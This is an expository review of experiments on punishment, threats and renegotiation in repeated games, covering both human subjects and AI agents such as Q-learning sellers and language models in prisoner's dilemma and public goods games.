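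In one version of the experiment, the partners could choose only high or low effort. In another, they could also choose medium effort. Adding this option should not matter to players who simply want the best subgame-perfect equilibrium. Under David Pearce's criterion for renegotiation, however, it rules out the harsh punishment needed to sustain high effort, because medium effort can be sustained with a milder one. The partners can then sustain at most medium effort.

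According to Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, participants rarely chose medium effort. They did not settle for less cooperation to get a punishment that both would be willing to carry out. The theory predicted the form of punishment better. When the criterion called for short punishments, more of the cooperative participants used forgiving strategies. They may have liked mild punishments for the reason the theory gives, without working out how much cooperation those punishments could support.

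### Talking after someone cheats

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, designed a game in which renegotiation should eliminate cooperation. Two sellers each choose a low, medium or high price, then choose again in a second period with different payoffs.

In the first period, each seller gets 60 if both choose the high price, but a seller who undercuts with the medium price gets 114. If each considered only this period, both would choose the low price and get 15 each. In the second period, any matching pair of prices is an equilibrium, and each seller gets 30 at the low price, 90 at the medium price and 120 at the high price.

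A seller gains 54 by undercutting in the first period. If the sellers respond with the medium price in the second period, the cheat loses only 30, which is too little to deter undercutting. If they respond with the low price, the cheat loses 90, which is enough. But the victim also loses 90, so sellers who can talk between the periods should agree to return to the high price, which removes the threat.

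The participants, 346 undergraduates, played up to 20 of these games, changing partners each time, and could not communicate in the first ten. By the tenth game, 86% chose the low price in the first period and 4% the high one. Cooper and Kühn then allowed different kinds of messages. The third column of the table shows how often the victim of a broken agreement still chose the high price in the second period.

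| Messages allowed | Participants | Victims who chose the high price anyway | High price in the first period, games 11 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | | Disappears |
| Proposed prices for the first period | 68 | 9% | Rises, then almost disappears |
| The same, plus plans for the second period | 74 | 33% | Rises, then falls to 12% |
| Free chat before the first period | 64 | 45% | Falls, then recovers to 72% |
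| Free chat before each period | 76 | 65% | Stays high throughout |

Participants did forgive cheating, and this weakened the threat of punishment. When sellers could chat after one had cheated the other, one of them proposed the high price in 89% of cases. Of the pairs in which someone proposed it, 64% then charged it, compared with 14% of the other pairs. Although cheating on an agreement raised a seller's total payoff by an average of 35 in games 15 and 16, people cheated less in this treatment than in any other.

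Cooper and Kühn's explanation is that the chat gave victims another way to punish. Of the players who had been cheated, 73% scolded the other player, sometimes in language the instructions had forbidden. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas". Scolding costs the victim almost nothing and does not stop the two from going back to the high price. Unlike a price war, it therefore remains a punishment even if they agree to forget the offence.

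The evidence that people feared a scolding is indirect. Cooper and Kühn compared the 56 participants who were never scolded with the 20 who were. The first group broke 2% of their agreements and the second 49%. But people usually had to cheat to get scolded, so the gap would be large even if nobody minded a scolding. Those who were scolded went on to break 52% of their agreements, so the scolding had no visible effect on them. Any deterrent effect must have been on the others, whose fear cannot be seen in the data. Cooper and Kühn call the deterrent effect an educated guess, and they doubt that it would extend to managers, who may not consider breaking a price agreement immoral.

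The result also depends on free conversation. When Cooper and Kühn allowed only fixed messages in a follow-up, including one between the periods, the chance to renegotiate made almost no difference. Ola Andersson and Erik Wengström ran a similar experiment with fixed messages and found that renegotiation reduced cooperation, as the theory predicts. The theory may describe people well when they can only make proposals, but less well when they can also express anger.

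A last doubt about the two-period design is that, in a similar game, Fréchette and Yuksel found that people's behavior in the final stage hardly depended on whether their partner had cooperated before. Cooper and Kühn, whose participants clearly did respond to cheating, attribute the contrast to differences in the payoffs.

### Whether unused threats do the work

The free chat before the first period gives the most direct evidence that a threat can deter people without being carried out. Participants who received an explicit threat were 26 percentage points less likely to cheat, after accounting for other messages and how both players had behaved before they could talk. Receiving any other kind of message had no significant effect. Participants who sent a threat were 40 points less likely to cheat, though they may have decided to cooperate before they wrote it.

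The severity of the threat also mattered. In the chat, every explicit threat was to choose the low price. Participants who could only pick from fixed messages made threats more often, but 90% of these were to choose the medium price, which is too mild a punishment to make cheating unprofitable. Those who received one of these mild threats cheated on 65% of their agreements, compared with 56% for everyone else.

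Threats do not explain all the cooperation, even in this experiment. In the first two games with free chat, cooperation was already high, but only four participants had an agreement to keep and received an explicit threat. Threats became common later, as cooperation recovered. When participants could chat before each period, explicit threats were rare throughout.

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, most cooperators write down strategies that punish defection, but this does not show that their partners cooperate because of the threat. Testing this requires changing only the players' ability to punish and seeing whether cooperation changes. Bernard, Fanning and Yuksel (2017) designed an experiment along these lines, in which one player makes a gift and the other chooses how generously to respond.

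Partners' beliefs about each other's threats are harder to observe. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, participants looked at records of play and built models of the strategies behind them. When several strategies fitted a record equally well, participants tended to infer one that punishes. People who infer such a strategy from steady cooperation may be deterred by a threat their partner never intended to make.

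## How AI agents punish and cooperate in repeated games

Experimenters can force an AI agent to defect, record how the others respond, then reset all the agents and try something else, which they cannot do with people. Most studies of AI agents in repeated games don't do this and report only how often the agents cooperate. As in laboratory experiments with people, a high rate of cooperation is consistent with many strategies, with or without a threat to punish defection.

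### Pricing agents that learned from scratch

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested how Q-learning sellers behave off the equilibrium path by forcing one to cut its price. A price war followed, but controls that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso later added suggest that it was not an effective deterrent.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) summarises a study by Kasberger, Martin, Normann and Werner that trained Q-learning programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The programs responded to the same economic factors as people, but cooperated less when cooperation was risky. When they kept the same partner, they rarely used grim trigger. Many cooperated only if both players had done the same thing in the last round, a strategy that few people choose.

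### Early language models

A Q-learning program starts with no knowledge of the game, whereas a language model was probably trained on textbook accounts of it. In the first studies of language models, Akata and colleagues found GPT-4 unforgiving after a single defection, but Fontana and colleagues found that early models forgave more and retaliated less than people do. GPT-4 also did not respond to changes in the chance that play would continue, and neither did pairs of GPT-3.5 agents in an early version of the Kasberger study, although that chance strongly affects how often experienced people cooperate.

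*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would spend tokens to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's project. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the group's members. In one of the groups, members could then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the target one token, and each token spent on a punishment took away three.

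| Players | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The o-series models, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, contributed less than the other models. Agents running o1-mini mostly avoided the group with sanctions, and their contributions eventually fell to zero. The models that cooperated best used almost only rewards, whereas people had mostly used punishment.

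A reward moves one token from one agent to another, so even a mistaken reward doesn't reduce the group's total, while a punishment destroys four tokens. In the single run of o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, agents contributed more than those at the lower settings but earned only 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 that everyone gets if nobody contributes. This is probably because punishments destroyed more tokens than cooperation created.

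No agent in the most cooperative groups contributed 5 tokens or fewer, so the experiment does not show how these agents would have treated a free rider. They may have cooperated to avoid losing rewards, or they may have matched what the others contributed. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the payoffs and rewrote the prompt as a story for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, each model's behaviour stayed largely the same.

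### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Newer models can act selfishly even without reasoning. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, on a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and gain by slightly undercutting the other. In single-round games, all the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned. Only the oldest, GPT-4o, often cooperated.

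The difference Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found may therefore have come more from which generation of models they tested than from reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models. The instructions also differed. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, while the earlier study suggested no goal.

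Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in four ways that could support cooperation:

- The same players meet repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round.
- Players change partners every round but can see a new partner's record.
- Players can let a mediator choose for them, and the mediator's move depends on who else has done so.
- Players can sign a contract that makes them pay each other depending on what they do.

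Their theorem shows that each of these can work in any game that has a stage-game equilibrium and another outcome every player prefers. The preferred outcome can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium under mediation or contracts, and under repetition or reputation if play is likely enough to continue. The proofs use the same kind of threat as Friedman's, a return to the worse equilibrium. When partners change, the result also requires players to see the records of a partner's past partners, which can help them tell a justified punishment from an unprovoked defection. Defecting throughout also remains an equilibrium under all four rules.

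The experiment found large differences between rules that, under the theorem, are equally capable of supporting cooperation. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average payoff after a simulation in which more successful models become more common.

| Rules | Average over all pairings | After selection |
|---|---|---|
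| One round only | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, partner's record only | 0.32 | |
| Changing partners, with records of past partners | 0.23 | |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With changing partners, models punished defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the last round. But they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record yet. Under the incentive condition, cooperating is worthwhile only if it leads to sufficiently better treatment than defecting does, and these models gave little reward for a good record. The extra information about past partners, which the theorem relies on, made matters worse.

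Mediators and contracts did better partly because one competent agent was enough to propose a good one. Each agent proposed a mediator or contract, all of them voted, and the group played under the winning proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other agents did. The threat was part of the contract, so no agent had to decide whether to carry it out. But the payoffs were unequal. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had simply cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56.

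In the repeated game, selection raised payoffs from 0.59 to 0.99 because models that cooperated with each other displaced those that did not. But the simulation included only the six tested models, and García and van Veelen found that new strategies can undermine a cooperative population.

Tewolde and colleagues set the chance of another round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and found that it made no difference to how much the models cooperated. This is consistent with the theory, because cooperation can be an equilibrium in their version of the game whenever that chance is above 1/2. People would probably have cooperated more at the higher values, though. A value below 1/2 would have been a better test, because no threat could then sustain cooperation.

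The study measured how models responded to defections that happened to occur, but did not force any. It showed each agent only the last three rounds. In a feud longer than that, an agent could not see who started it, which it would need to know to follow the repayment strategy.

### People against GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos had 180 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2, and another 54 play against each other. Each person played seven games, and each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Mutual cooperation paid 30 points and mutual defection 17, while a lone defector got 37 and a lone cooperator got 0. On the running example's scale, a lone defector gets about 3.1 and a lone cooperator about -2.6. The critical discount factor is 0.35.

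Some people could not communicate with the model, some chatted with it before each game, and some chatted before every round. The table gives the results for games against GPT-5.2. The third row is derived from the study's figures.

| | No chat | Chat before each game | Chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the person cooperated | 49% | 84% | 85% |
| Games in which cooperation broke down | 64% | 27% | 32% |
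| Games in which the person defected first | 64% | 22% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2's estimated use of tit-for-tat | 90% | 47% | 64% |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round in about 90% of games or more, and it almost never defected first. When a person defected and the two could not chat, it nearly always retaliated, for an average of 2.4 rounds. In roughly 60% of cases, it kept defecting until the game ended. Anwar and Georgalos interpret this as a sign that the model is less forgiving than people. But a tit-for-tat player also defects until the end if the other player does, and an estimated 40% of people in the no-chat condition always defected. GPT-5.2 was estimated to play mostly tit-for-tat, which suggests that it would usually have resumed cooperating if the person had.

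GPT-5.2's threat was therefore real, but many people did not act as if they knew about it when there was no chat. Someone who always defects against tit-for-tat in this game averages 21 points per round, while someone who cooperates averages 30. Joint cooperation rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three, perhaps because people learned how the model responds. A single conversation before the game had a much larger effect.

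People cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person when they could chat before every round. People often cooperate less with machines than with other people in one-round games without communication, but this study did not find that pattern. The difference may partly reflect the setup, since people had 120 seconds to chat with the model but only 40 seconds with each other, and most of the sessions against GPT-5.2 took place at a different university. By the last three games, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

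The strategies people used against GPT-5.2 are harder to establish. With chat before every round, the estimates suggest that 40% of people cooperated unconditionally with the model. Against another person, 15% did so and 40% played tit-for-tat. But these two strategies differ only after a defection, and just 16% of the rounds against GPT-5.2 in that condition followed one. Many people may have seemed to cooperate unconditionally only because the model never defected against them.

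### Threats and offers to forgive

Anwar and Georgalos compared what players said with what they did next. Players who had promised to cooperate as long as the other did kept their word in 94% to 98% of the cases that could be checked. Players who had threatened to punish defection carried out the threat in only half of the 108 cases where the partner then defected. Those who had talked of forgiveness or repairing the relationship followed through in 49% of 138 cases.

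The study attributes the empty threats to the participants, but its figures suggest that GPT-5.2 made most of them. The 108 threats come from the condition with chat before every round, where only 1.6% of people's 849 statements, or about 14, contained a threat. Even if all 14 were among the 108, the model made at least 94. GPT-5.2 must then have carried out between 43% and 57% of its threats. By the same reasoning, it made most of the statements about forgiveness.

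Without chat, GPT-5.2 punished almost every defection. When players could talk before every round, they had a chance to make up before the punishment began, and the average length of punishment fell to 0.85 rounds. The model announced punishments but often dropped them after another conversation. Farrell and Maskin saw this weakness in threats that hurt both sides.

A threat that a player carries out half the time may be too weak to deter defection. In this game, defecting gains 7 points and one round of mutual defection loses 13, or 10.4 after discounting at δ = 0.8. If punishment lasts one round and the defector defects during it, the chance of punishment must be at least 67%. People did defect first more often when they could chat before every round (30% of games) than when they could chat only once (22%). The difference may be due to chance, and overall cooperation was no lower, since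 pairs who could chat every round also recovered faster.

### Punishing the wrong players

In groups, punishment works only if it falls on low contributors. Two 2026 studies of smaller, open-weight models found that it often did not. In both, four agents played ten rounds of a public goods game in which each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member. In some groups, agents could also pay 1 token to take 3 from another member. In human experiments, this option had raised last-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20.

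In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran the game with Qwen 2.5 models, released in 2024. The option to punish lowered last-round contributions at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens. Models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished members more the more they had contributed. Agents that learned from this would contribute less. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, leaned towards punishing low contributors.

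Some people also punish high contributors, and one explanation is that free riders take revenge on whoever punished them. Teo tested for revenge among agents by comparing how much punishment they received in one round with how much they gave in the next, and found almost no relationship. The test is limited because the agents did not know who had punished them. However, two of the three mid-sized models were already biased against high contributors in the first round, before anyone had been punished.

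Teo warns that the targeting is unstable. It changed with the size of the model and the wording of the prompt, and the 7-billion-parameter model even punished low contributors more in the first round. A program also extracted the amounts from the models' answers and recorded unreadable answers as no punishment. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" had no consistent effect on contributions.

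Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open-weight models from 2025 and earlier. Of the nine models that allowed a comparison, four contributed significantly less in the last round when punishment was available, one of them by about half of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished, and their contributions did not change.

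These results conflict with the high contributions that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues saw in groups with sanctions. In their game, agents could reward each other or leave a group whose sanctions they disliked. Their best cooperators were also larger models. Teo's and Bin Tareaf's agents could sanction only by destroying payoffs, so a poorly aimed sanction was always a loss.

### Prompts and remembered experiments

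Bin Tareaf also tested how much the models' behaviour depends on details that should not matter. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with textbook payoffs, ten of the twelve models cooperated at least 73% of the time and the other two at most 7%. None fell in the 20% to 50% range typical of human experiments.

Listing the two actions in the opposite order, with the same words and payoffs, lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and by 40 for Llama 3.1. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points. Experimenters using different versions of the prompt could therefore disagree about whether the same model almost always or almost never cooperates.

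To test whether models were recalling moves or calculating them, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was the best choice in every round. Three of ten models still defected in the last round, as players of the ordinary game often do, although they gained nothing by it. They seem to have repeated a familiar pattern rather than worked out the changed game.

Other evidence on last rounds is mixed. Teo's Qwen 2.5 models kept contributing even when the prompt stated that the final round had come. According to Teo, a 2026 benchmark by Affonso of 25 models in 38 games found that cooperation collapsed in the last round. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end and an 80% chance of continuing after each round. Teo argues that the model recognised the type of game but did not reason about its position within it. Full contributions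 can be sustained in that game if the discount factor is at least 1/2, so the extra cooperation could have been an equilibrium.

Models may also cooperate more in games that are familiar from their training text. The models in *CoopEval* did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues think this may be because it appears so often in that text. In a separate study, GPT-5.2 almost always opened with cooperation when it played the prisoner's dilemma against people. In *CoopEval*, it often defected in the first round of the repeated public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. The two studies also gave it different amounts of reasoning and different partners, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, its cooperation in a famous game is weak evidence of how it would behave in an unfamiliar one.

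Bin Tareaf's study also shows why it matters to test behaviour off the equilibrium path. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 100 points and the other can reject the offer, which normally leaves both with nothing, so rejecting a low offer is a form of costly punishment. Because each model played against a copy of itself, most models never received the low offers that would have best tested whether they punish.

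Bin Tareaf then presented them with a fixed set of offers between 10 and 50. Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5 rejected nearly all of them, including fair ones, so their rejections could not encourage fair offers. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, even an offer of 10 in a version of the game where rejecting would have paid it 40. Only a small version of DeepSeek's R1, trained to reason, rejected and accepted offers at about the right level in that game.

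### When reasoning agents reach cooperative equilibria

These experiments don't show what models would do if they reasoned well about their partner. Kang's agents that look only one action ahead end up near a stage-game equilibrium. Kang also studies agents that form hypotheses about the partner's whole strategy. In each round, such an agent picks one hypothesis at random, favoring the more likely ones, and follows the best long-term plan against it.

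Kang proves that such agents eventually play almost as they would in some Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. The result requires each agent to give at least some weight to the strategy its partner actually uses, and it excludes certain games of pure conflict, such as rock-paper-scissors. A version of the result also holds for agents that have to learn their own payoffs from noisy experience.

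Kang tested three versions of Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with each version playing a copy of itself. One version used no special method, one predicted the partner's next action before choosing its own, and one used the random-hypothesis method. In theory, predicting one action ahead generally cannot sustain cooperation, but inferring strategies and planning ahead can. Kang reports that the results agreed with this theory.

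The guarantee covers only what happens along the path of play. An agent that always cooperates never finds out how its partner would have responded to a defection, so its belief about the threat can stay wrong forever. Two agents that would never punish could both cooperate because each suspects the other of playing grim trigger, and their play would look exactly like an equilibrium.
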